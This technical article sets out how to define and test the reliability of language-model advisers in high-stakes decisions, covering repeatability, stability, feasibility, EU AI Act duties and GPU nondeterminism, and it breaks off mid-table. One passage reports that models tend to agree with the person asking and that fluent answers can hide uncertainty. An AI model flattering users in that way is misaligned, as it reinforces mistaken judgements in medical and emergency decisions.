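# Reliability requirements for language-model advisers in high-stakes decisions: how to define them and test them

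## What a language-model adviser is and how its reliability differs from its accuracy

A language-model adviser is a system that uses a large language model to recommend an action to a person, who then decides whether to take it. For example, a doctor might ask it which dose to give, a loan officer might ask whether to approve an application, and a control-room operator might ask whether to shut a valve. The recommendation is the action the system proposes, such as "reduce the dose", however it is worded. Answers with almost no sentences in common can therefore make the same recommendation, although changing a single word can also reverse it.

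Accuracy is the share of cases in which the adviser's recommendation is right. Reliability describes how the adviser behaves across cases, repetitions and conditions. It includes whether the adviser gives the same advice when it sees the same case again, whether its failures are predictable, and whether its advice arrives in time and in a usable form. An adviser can be accurate but unreliable, partly because of how language models produce text.

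### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on units of text called tokens, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, called the context, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is called a logit, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

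Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, work through a toy case. A customer-service system has received the words "refund order please", and its vocabulary holds only four possible next tokens, each of which stands for an action. The model gives "look up the order" a logit of 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35, "ask for clarification" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

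pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator can sometimes set. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the token with the highest score, and a high one spreads it out. The table gives the probabilities that Hydari and Iqbal compute at three temperatures. The last column sums the squares of those probabilities in each row, which gives the chance that two separate draws pick the same action.

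| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny | Two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 47% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 32% |

The software then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 the toy system looks up the order in about 64 runs of 100. The software appends the chosen token to the context, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again, until the answer is complete. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero in the formula, so most software decodes greedily at that setting. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but a deployed service can still return different text because of its hardware and serving software.

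Since every token becomes part of the context for the next, an early difference between two runs can lead to further differences. Often only the phrasing changes. But Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run, and those whose status is "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries have nearly the same text but return different sets of customers.

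Many current models also generate a long stretch of text before they answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call these models reasoning systems and the intermediate steps chains of thought; the extra steps help most on complex problems in mathematics, programming and science. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these reasoning tokens for one request, and the reasoning text is hidden from the customer. The model produces this text by the same loop of scoring, picking and appending, so a recommendation can rest on thousands of picks, compared with a few dozen for a short direct answer. The mechanism alone doesn't show whether the extra picks make the recommendation less stable for a given kind of case, because different chains of thought can lead to the same recommendation.

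Reasoning also takes some controls away from the buyer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that has reasoning switched on, and they cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide. A hospital whose contract required a temperature of zero therefore could not use that model. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, documents a similar restriction for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It accepts only an adaptive mode, in which the model sets whether and how much to reason for each request. The amount of reasoning, and so the waiting time, then varies from case to case.

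### Where the adviser begins and ends

Hardly anyone consults a bare model. Bengio and colleagues separate the model from the system that developers build around it, with GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. An adviser is a system in this sense, and it has five kinds of parts. Take one that recommends drug doses on a hospital ward:

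- the model, which generates the text;
- the prompt, which holds the standing instructions that the hospital wrote and the doctor's question;
- the retrieved data, such as the patient's latest blood results and the relevant page of the dosing guideline;
- the tools, such as a calculator for kidney function;
- the checks, such as a rule that blocks any dose above the legal maximum.

The doctor is just outside this boundary. She receives the recommendation, may have information that the adviser lacks (the patient looks worse than you would expect from the numbers), and is responsible for what happens next. A test of the adviser therefore covers everything up to the moment she reads the recommendation, and what she does with it needs a separate test.

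Defining the adviser this broadly matters in practice because its advice can change for reasons outside the model. If it recommends a full dose on Monday and a reduced dose on Tuesday for the same patient, a new blood result may have come in overnight, and the change may be right. The search component may instead have fetched a different edition of the guideline, in which case the adviser has a fault although the model did nothing unusual. Or the model may have sampled different tokens. Hydari and Iqbal list several such sources of variation, including token sampling, context assembly, live databases and timeouts. A fixed random seed controls only the sampling, so someone who tests the model alone, with a frozen prompt on a laboratory computer, will miss most of the others. A good check can also make an adviser acceptable even if its model occasionally proposes an absurd dose.

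A test result is specific to a configuration, meaning everything the testers held fixed: the model version, the prompt, the settings, the tools, the data snapshot, the serving software and the hardware. If any of these changes, the old result may no longer apply.

### Two advisers that are right in 90 cases of 100

Two hypothetical dosing advisers each choose between a full and a reduced dose for the same 100 patients, and each chooses correctly for 90 of them.

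On every run, the steady adviser gets the dose wrong for the ten patients on dialysis and right for everyone else. The scattered adviser also gets ten patients wrong, but a different ten each time, with no pattern anyone can find.

An accuracy score cannot distinguish the steady adviser from the scattered one, but they are very different tools on the ward. Once the hospital has found the steady adviser's weakness, it can write a one-line rule that sends every dialysis patient to a specialist, and the remaining 90 recommendations are all correct. No such rule exists for the scattered adviser. To catch its ten errors, the doctors have to work out all 100 doses themselves, so the adviser saves them no work. If it is run twice on the same patients, it recommends a different dose the second time for an average of 18 of the 100. Over five runs, it recommends the wrong dose at least once for about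 41 of them.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) base their case for measuring reliability separately from accuracy on this distinction, and they use metrics inspired by aviation and nuclear engineering. They argue that a very capable system can be unreliable, while a weaker one can be highly reliable within a known range of tasks. They write about agents, which act as well as advise, but the same reasoning applies to advisers.

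The steady adviser's errors are harmless only after somebody has recognised them, so it is not simply the better of the two. Until then, it gives every dialysis patient the wrong dose at every visit, and asking again brings the same wrong answer. Running the scattered adviser three times and taking the majority answer would cut its error rate from 10% to about 3% if its errors were independent from run to run. They seldom would be, because sampling varies most where the leading scores lie close together, so a real model's unstable answers tend to cluster on particular cases. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, so the hospital needs to know which kind its adviser has, and it cannot learn this from the 90% accuracy figure.

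Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same research, that an autonomous system in a high-stakes setting would need an accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They doubt that systems built on language models are on course to reach that level. The range is their judgement, not a measurement. At 99% accuracy, a hospital that asks for 10,000 recommendations a year gets 100 wrong ones, and if the errors follow no pattern, its staff cannot tell which recommendations to double-check.

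### What the person who decides can catch

An adviser has a safeguard that an autonomous system lacks, because a person must agree before anything happens. Rabanser and colleagues call this reviewer a backstop and recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous systems. By their reasoning, a tool that succeeds in 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably in the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

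A person is a better safeguard against bad advice when they can check it before acting on it. A pharmacist can check a dose against a table in seconds. A surgeon deciding whether to operate or a judge deciding whether to grant bail has no such table, and may learn the outcome only months later, if ever. *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (2025) makes the same distinction. It argues that language models are dependable where people can check the output before they act, and that their value is much less clear in strategic decisions under uncertainty. The paper also describes how advice can make a decision worse. People anchor on a first impression, and models tend to agree with the person asking, which strengthens that impression.

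Fluent wording makes checking even harder. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, a paper on decision support in high-stakes settings, Nias, Aryal and colleagues argue that many of the risks come from how people interpret and trust answers that contain no obvious factual error. A coherent, confident answer can hide uncertainty or leave out an assumption that its conclusion depends on.

Instability also does harm because the doctor sees only one run and cannot tell how likely its answer was. In the toy example at temperature 1, "look up the order" had a probability of 64%, but she would have seen the same words had it been 99%. The adviser's developers cannot always find out either. Under OpenAI's guide, for example, they must remove the options that return token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Those probabilities would be a rough guide at best, because they describe the next token and not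 the correctness of the advice. If a doctor who distrusts the answer keeps asking until she gets the dose she first had in mind, an unstable adviser will eventually give it. With the scattered adviser, and a patient for whom her first idea is wrong, three tries give her a 27% chance of hearing it confirmed.

### Five properties to require

A buyer or regulator can ask for five properties, each covering a different way advice can fail a person.

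- Repeatability: when someone submits the same case again, the adviser gives the same recommendation, whatever the wording.
- Stability under changes of input: a change that should not matter, such as a paraphrase or a new order of the options, leaves the recommendation alone. A change that should matter, such as a blood value that crosses a treatment threshold, alters it.
- Feasibility: the recommended action satisfies every hard constraint at the time when someone would carry it out. The drug is in stock, and the patient is not allergic to it.
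- Checkable grounds: a person, or a program independent of the model, can trace the recommendation to the sources, data, calculations and rules on which it is supposed to rest, and can test whether they support it.
- Bounded response time: the answer arrives before a stated deadline in all but a small, stated share of requests, and a fallback, an action that the organisation has fixed beforehand, covers the rest.

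Repeatability and stability are worth separating because an adviser can have one without the other. A system that stores its answer to every question and returns it whenever the identical question is asked is perfectly repeatable, but it may recommend something else if the doctor changes the punctuation. Some authors treat the two properties as one. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, uses "stability" for both consistency over repeated runs and resilience to small changes.

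An adviser can meet all five requirements and still give a wrong recommendation, so accuracy needs its own requirement. *When Stability Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction in its work on gene data, measuring stability across repeated runs separately from agreement with a statistical reference.

The list omits determinism because an adviser can be repeatable without it, and it does not help with the other properties. A deterministic adviser returns exactly the same output whenever it receives the same input under the same configuration. This makes it repeatable and helps engineers reproduce faults. But an adviser that words its answer differently each time and always recommends the reduced dose is also repeatable, and that is enough for the doctor. The steady adviser could be deterministic, and the ten dialysis patients would still get the wrong dose.

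## Writing a requirement that can be tested

A requirement is testable if people who test the same system separately would reach the same verdict, apart from differences due to chance. A contract requirement that "the adviser must be consistent" doesn't meet this standard. Suppose the adviser is given the same case ten times and produces ten differently worded answers that all recommend the same action. The contract would allow one tester to report a failure because the wording varies and another to report a pass because the recommendation stays the same.

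An invented example shows what such a requirement has to contain. An ambulance service uses a language-model adviser to recommend which of three hospitals, North, Central or East, should take an emergency patient. The hospital must have a free bed and be at most 30 minutes' drive away. A patient with a suspected stroke also needs a stroke unit, which only Central and East have. The adviser reads the ambulance crew's report, a live register of beds and the estimated drive times. Within 20 seconds, it must name one hospital, or answer "none" if no hospital qualifies. A dispatcher accepts or overrules the answer. If the adviser is late, answers "none" or fails a check, the dispatcher's screen shows a preset fallback, which is the hospital listed for that address in the service's district plan. The plan has a separate entry for suspected strokes. The dispatcher then phones that hospital to confirm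 that it has a free bed.

### The parts of a testable requirement

The service should first choose the test cases. A random sample of last year's calls shows how often the recommendation would flip in ordinary work. But it will include few patients for whom two hospitals are almost equally good, and the recommendation is most likely to flip for those patients. The testers may therefore want a second set made up only of such cases. They should report the two sets separately, because pooling them can hide a high flip rate in the second set.

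They then fix the configuration, which for a repeatability test includes a frozen copy of the bed register.

The testers also need to agree to compare only the name of the recommended hospital, and on how to extract it from an answer that may be a whole paragraph. The safest way is to have the adviser put the name in a separate output field. If another language model extracts the name from the paragraph, its mistakes will affect the result. The specification should also define how to count a refusal or an answer that names two hospitals.

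The relation is what must be true of the things compared, and it differs between properties. For repeatability, the adviser must name the same hospital in every run. After a decision-relevant change, it must name a different one. For example, if Central loses its last bed, the adviser may no longer name Central. For feasibility, a single recommendation must be consistent with the facts about beds, stroke units and roads, rather than with another run.

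The threshold is the highest failure rate allowed for the relation. It needs a confidence level because an adviser can pass a small test by luck. An adviser that flips in 10% of cases will show no flips in a 20-case test about one time in eight. With a 95% confidence level, an adviser whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit passes at most 5% of the time. The number of cases needed depends on the threshold. The requirement must also state the number of runs per case, since the same adviser will show more flips over five runs than over two.

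The last part of the requirement is what happens on failure. The parties should agree beforehand on the consequence of a failed test, such as keeping the configuration out of use, or they will be tempted to renegotiate the threshold once they have seen the result. A failure in live use needs a separate response because a patient is waiting. In this example, that response is the fallback.

### What counts as the same output

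People disagree about what "consistent" means mostly because they differ on what counts as the same. There are five common levels of sameness, and a test at any of them can raise a false alarm or miss a difference that matters.

| Two outputs are the same if they have | A harmless difference that fails the test | A difference that the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | A new time stamp in the output file | None within the output |
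| Identical text | "Take her to Central" and "Central should take her" | A change in data sent alongside the text |
| Similar meaning | A much longer explanation | A different hospital in an otherwise unchanged paragraph |
| The same recommendation | A switch between two equally good hospitals | A missing warning, or a different reason |
| Equal consequences | None, if the estimate of consequences is right | A switch that staff cannot explain to the patient's family |

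Requiring identical output, bit for bit, means requiring determinism. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the US aviation regulator requires this of flight-critical software. A dispatcher's worry would be closer to another of their examples, an insurance system that approves a claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next.

Even a test that compares decisions can be too coarse. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency records only whether each run succeeded or failed. If Central is the right hospital, and the adviser names North on one run and East on the next, both runs count as failures and the adviser looks consistent. This measure may be adequate for a benchmark, but in the ambulance service, two patients with the same condition would go to different hospitals, both of them wrong.

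Equal consequences is the level closest to what people care about, and it is the hardest to test. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, examine the use of language models to label texts for statistical analysis. They show that a few changed labels can shift the final estimates if they fall on influential observations, even when the overall quality score hardly moves. They therefore recommend examining the spread of the final estimates directly. Similarly, the ambulance service could estimate how much delay or risk each switch of hospital adds for the patient. But clinicians would then have to judge every pair of hospitals for every case, and the test's accuracy would depend on their estimates.

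Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also propose a looser standard for repeated studies, under which a replication succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if the outputs are not identical. This suits a researcher who averages over thousands of labels much better than it suits a dispatcher. An adviser that named Central for a particular patient in 64% of runs in March and again in June would meet the standard, but the recommendation for that patient would still come from a single run. The service could use the standard to compare whole test results before and after a software update.

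For most advisers, the best default is to require the same recommendation. The recommendation is what the person acts on, and a program can compare recommendations without anyone having to model the consequences. This test will wrongly flag switches between equally good options, but a threshold slightly above zero allows for them. The recommendation should include any warning that the dispatcher must act on, such as "call the stroke team now", because otherwise the comparison won't cover it.

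### What a text-similarity score can miss

Setting the requirement at the level of similar meaning is tempting because software can score similarity for any text without anyone defining a recommendation. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, used this measure to test both models on H5N1 bird flu. They took 15 questions from Reddit discussions, such as whether thoroughly cooked meat from infected poultry is safe to eat, and wrote five more versions of each that asked for different styles of reasoning, for example "think step by step" or "start with a prior belief". They put every original question and every version to each model 30 times at a temperature of 1.0, which produced 5,400 answers.

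Dalla Pria and colleagues scored the answers with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The team rescaled the cosine to run from 0 to 1, which puts unrelated texts at 0.5.

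| Model | Identical prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.968 | 0.966 |

GPT-5's answers were apparently more similar to one another when the question changed than when it stayed the same. The difference was statistically significant and appeared in 13 of the 15 questions. Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant difference.

The scoring method explains much of the odd GPT-5 result. For identical prompts, Dalla Pria and colleagues compared all 435 pairs of individual answers to a question. For reworded prompts, they first averaged the 30 answers to each version and then compared the five averages. Averaging removes most of the random variation between runs, so the scoring favors the reworded prompts. They list this as a limitation and warn against comparing the averaged score with scores from pairwise methods, but they make that comparison themselves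 when they test GPT-5's gap.

A short calculation gives the size of the advantage. If individual answers have an average cosine of c, two averages of R answers each, drawn from the same source, have a cosine of about

c / (c + (1 − c) / R)

GPT-5's score of 0.932 corresponds to a cosine of 0.864 before rescaling. With R = 30, the formula gives 0.995, or 0.997 after rescaling. GPT-5 should therefore have scored about 0.997 on the reworded prompts if rewording had made no difference, but it scored 0.962. Applying the formula in reverse to 0.962 gives a similarity of about 0.90 between individual answers to two different wordings, which is lower than the 0.932 for identical prompts. This calculation assumes that the answers to each reworded version varied as much as the answers to the original. They may have varied less, and they were certainly longer. Even so, the published scores don't show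 that GPT-5 is more stable under rewording than under repetition, and they probably indicate that it is less stable.

The larger problem for an adviser is that answers giving opposite advice can still get a high score. In the study, GPT-5's answers to the original questions averaged 1,586 tokens. Two answers of that length could describe the same patient, beds and roads, and differ only in the hospital they name at the end. Because each vector summarises a whole answer, the two vectors might hardly differ. Averaging over pairs also hides a single dangerous answer. If one answer in 30 recommends something dangerous, it appears in only 29 of the 435 pairs. If those pairs score 0.85 and the rest score 0.97, the average is still 0.96.

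Several of the bird-flu questions are essentially yes-or-no questions, so the researchers could have counted how often the answer reversed. Under rewording, both models scored lowest on one of these questions: whether H5N1 can pass from person to person. The low score might mean that the models sometimes said yes and sometimes no, or only that they discussed different evidence. The score doesn't show which, and other researchers must ask for access to the answers because the companies' terms of service restrict publication.

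The measure can still be useful. Dalla Pria and colleagues wanted to know whether the public gets broadly the same information each time, and for open questions there may be no single recommendation to extract. But a requirement that uses such a score must name the embedding model as well as the threshold. When Dalla Pria and colleagues repeated their scoring with three other embedding models, the four agreed closely on which questions got the most repeatable answers from GPT-5, but only moderately for Gemini 3 Flash. The requirement must also define its terms. Dalla Pria and colleagues use "reproducibility" to mean similarity across rewordings, whereas Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use it to mean similar findings on new data.

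### Where the threshold comes from

The best basis for a threshold is usually the cost of an error. Aviation works this way: Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For an adviser, the calculation starts from the harm that the organisation is prepared to accept and works back to a failure rate:

p = H / (N × m × h)

The highest acceptable share of bad recommendations is p = H / (N × m × h), where H is the number of harmed patients the service will tolerate per year, N is the number of recommendations per year, m is the share of bad recommendations that the dispatchers miss, and h is the share of missed ones that harm a patient. Suppose the service makes 10,000 recommendations a year, the dispatchers miss one infeasible hospital in ten, and one in five of the missed ones harms a patient. If the service will tolerate one harmed patient every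 five years, then H = 0.2 and p = 0.2 / (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.001, or one infeasible recommendation in 1,000.

The weak point in this calculation is m, because dispatchers who have seen hundreds of good recommendations may stop checking. If they miss half of the bad ones, the limit becomes five times stricter. A service that has never measured how often its staff catch bad recommendations should assume that m is high. Different failures also deserve different limits. A flip between two hospitals that both qualify may delay care by a few minutes, but sending a stroke patient to a hospital without a stroke unit may mean the patient misses the treatment entirely.

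A requirement can also use human disagreement as a benchmark, which is attractive because the people the adviser replaces do not agree perfectly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that two trained people given the same instructions will label the same texts differently, and that critics often hold language models to a standard that established methods rarely meet. Physicians also often disagree about the same patient, and researchers have measured how much.

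However, the comparison has to be like with like. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera criticise an earlier study for comparing the variation across several different models with the variation within one pool of human workers. A hospital could make a similar mistake in its adviser's favour by rerunning one adviser and comparing the flips with the disagreement between different doctors. The fair comparison for reruns is one doctor who sees the same case again without recognising it. Where doctors disagree widely, matching their level of agreement may be too low a bar, particularly if the disagreement would harm a patient.

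Human labeling errors also limit how strict an accuracy threshold can usefully be. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used machine-learning test sets, which found that on average at least 3.3% of the reference labels were wrong. With that many errors in the answer key, a tester can't distinguish 98% accuracy from 99%. A repeatability test avoids this problem because it needs no answer key.

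### What EU law requires

A buyer might look for the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. The hospital adviser would probably be one. The Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes systems for dispatching emergency services and for emergency patient triage. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance don't include choosing the receiving hospital, but they come close. One is a system that classifies emergency calls and routes responders. Another only assists the person taking the call, so leaving the final decision to a dispatcher wouldn't by itself take the adviser out of the category.

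Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its life. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for which the article suggests backup or fail-safe plans. The article gives no figure for the appropriate level, which according to *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage of the Act, depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, lists yes-or-no checks for showing compliance, such as whether the provider has documented its error rates and completed robustness tests.

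"Consistently" seems to mean that the system must maintain its level of accuracy throughout its life. Even the scattered dosing adviser, with its steady 90%, could arguably meet that requirement. The duty of resilience to inconsistencies may require more, but the article doesn't explicitly require the same recommendation for the same case. A buyer who wants repeatability should write it into the contract.

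The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically over its lifetime. The events must be relevant for identifying risks and substantial modifications, and for monitoring the system after sale and in operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to decide which events are relevant. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. A log would have this gap if it showed that the adviser recommended Central but not whether the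 dispatcher looked at the bed count.

The European Commission's *Article 14* text on human oversight requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system makes recommendations. The article sets no minimum for how many bad recommendations overseers should catch, which is the number needed for the cost calculation. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two people separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

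The three articles set no numerical limit for flips, infeasible advice or response time. The closest they come is requiring providers to state their accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, so providers choose the figure themselves. A buyer can make that figure a contractual threshold, but it covers only accuracy.

These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026. One reason they give is that the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply are late. For the listed high-risk uses, including emergency dispatch, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before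 the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public ambulance service that buys an adviser in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before these duties apply.

### The hospital adviser's five requirements

The numbers below are invented, like the rest of the example, and only the feasibility limit comes from the cost calculation. An ambulance service has to supply its own. All five requirements are tested on the same configuration, which the test report records in full. Unless otherwise stated, the cases are a random sample of last year's emergency calls, with the bed and traffic data as they stood at the time of each call. Every threshold must hold with 95% confidence. A configuration that fails any test stays out of use until a corrected version passes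 all five.

1. Repeatability: the testers submit each case five times in separate sessions, with all data frozen. In at least 98% of cases, the adviser gives the same answer all five times, meaning the same hospital or "none". The wording may vary. In live use, a dispatcher who happens to get two different answers for the same unchanged case uses the fallback and reports the case.

2. Stability under changes of input: for each case, the testers prepare one version that paraphrases the crew's report and another that lists the hospitals in a different order. In at least 97% of cases, the adviser gives the same answer to both versions as to the original. The testers also take each case in which the adviser named a hospital and make one change that rules this hospital out, such as removing its last bed, lengthening the drive from 29 to 31 minutes or, if it was North, adding signs of a stroke.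 In at least 99% of these cases, the adviser stops naming that hospital. Without this half of the requirement, an adviser that always answered "Central" would pass. If a live update rules out the hospital on the screen, the screen withdraws it and the adviser starts again; the fallback appears if no new answer arrives within the original 20 seconds.

3. Feasibility: a program independent of the model checks each recommendation against the bed register, the list of stroke units and the estimated drive time. At the moment when the dispatcher accepts a recommendation and the hospital reserves the bed, the hospital meets all three constraints in at least 99.9% of cases. An answer of "none" counts as a failure if any hospital qualified, since otherwise the adviser could pass by never recommending anything. The testers count what reaches the dispatcher, so a bad proposal that the program blocks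 is not a failure here. In live use, the fallback replaces it. Showing 99.9% with this confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a single failure, so last year's calls are enough.

4. Checkable grounds: next to the hospital's name, the screen shows the number of free beds with the time of the count, the estimated drive time, any stroke signs that the crew reported and the reason for rejecting each other hospital. In at least 99% of cases, every item matches its source, and the items together are enough to justify the choice under the service's rules. If an item fails this comparison in live use, the screen withholds the recommendation and shows the fallback. The system stores what the dispatcher saw, what she decided and the configuration that produced the recommendation.

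5. Bounded response time: the testers send requests at the rate of the busiest hour of the past year. The clock starts when the dispatcher presses the request key and stops when a complete recommendation that has passed its checks is on her screen. This takes at most 20 seconds in at least 99% of requests. In every remaining request, the fallback appears at 20 seconds, and an answer that arrives later does not replace it, because by then the dispatcher may already be on the phone to the other hospital.

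## Making the same input give the same output

On most servers, a language model doesn't reliably give the same word-for-word answer to the same request, even with greedy decoding. It should, because its weights stay fixed while it is in use, so the same text should always produce the same logits.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download, with the temperature at zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

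### Why the answers diverge

The cause begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example with 0.1 and 10²⁰:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1 + 0 = 0.1

In the first line, the sum in brackets needs 22 digits. The usual format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 disappears. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. The company also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. It got 102 different results, all close to zero.

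To compute a logit, the server adds up very long lists of numbers, usually on a GPU, a processor with many cores that share the work. Each type of operation, such as multiplying two matrices, is handled by a small program called a kernel, which divides the additions among the cores. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If there is only one request, the kernel splits its numbers between two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core can take whole requests and add each request's numbers one after another, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

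Suppose a is 1,000, the other three numbers are 4, and the computer keeps three significant digits. The split sum is 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The one-by-one sum stays at 1,000, because rounding removes each added 4. The exact answer is 1,012. Real kernels usually add with more digits, so their differences are much smaller.

A server works on several requests at once, in a group called a batch. The batch's size changes as requests arrive and finish, so the server may add the numbers for the same question in a different order when it is busy than when it is quiet.

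Thinking Machines Lab argues that another explanation engineers have often given, that GPU cores finish in a random order and the GPU adds their results in that order, is mostly wrong for language models. It ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits each time. The kernels that generate text normally avoid operations whose result depends on which core finishes first. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same outputs, but a user controls only one request in the set.

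These rounding differences change the chosen token only when the leading candidates are nearly tied, which is rare. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first one at a time and then at six per second, with every answer fixed at 512 tokens. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched completely. After the first difference, most pairs diverged almost at once, because the changed token became part of the context for every later one.

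Longer answers are more likely to diverge. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 10,000 came out differently under load. A 100-token answer would then diverge about 1% of the time, and a 10,000-token chain of thought about 63% of the time.

### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Thinking Machines Lab addresses this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. The operations that need these kernels are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens).

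Attention is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. A standard kernel splits the context evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy, so a context of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. Under a different load it may use a different number of pieces, which changes the order of the additions. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size instead. With a size of 256, the same context always splits into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232.

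With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some work on the attention kernel, about 60% longer than the standard software.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models on servers, have since added modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode as fully deterministic, and as compatible with features that split long prompts and reuse earlier work. A year later, other researchers tested both modes with exactly these features.

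### Testing the deterministic modes

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if, under a fixed configuration, any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state get the same results, whatever else the server is doing. At every output position that both requests reach, the logits must be bit-for-bit identical and the token must be the same.

A seed sets the sampler state, which is the starting point of the random number generator. A system can therefore meet the definition at any temperature, as long as it repeats its random draws. Comparing logits makes the test very sensitive, because it shows rounding differences that haven't yet changed a word. But the definition doesn't require the system to return a correct answer, or to return one at all. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned zeros would satisfy it.

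The tests vary four things that a server may do differently between runs. A server first processes the prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). It caches its intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

- Batching: the server processes a prompt alone and in batches of two, four and eight.
- Prompt chunking: it reads a prompt in one go and in pieces of 64 to 1,024 tokens.
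- Prefill against decode: it generates an answer, and a second server then reads the same prompt and answer as input. The logits at each position should match.
- Cache reuse: it processes a prompt with an empty cache, and again when an earlier request has left results that it can reuse.

Qin and colleagues made 784 comparisons for each model and set-up. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every comparison with both attention kernels they tried, FlashAttention-3 and one written in the Triton language. SGLang's deterministic mode also matched in every comparison with FlashAttention-3. With its Triton kernel, it matched in all the batching and chunking tests and in 13 of 14 cache-reuse comparisons, but in only 3 of 384 comparisons of prefill against decode.

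With Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, all four deterministic set-ups had mismatches in every category. The table shows how many comparisons matched.

| Set-up with Gemma3-4B | Batching (of 296) | Chunking (of 90) | Prefill against decode (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
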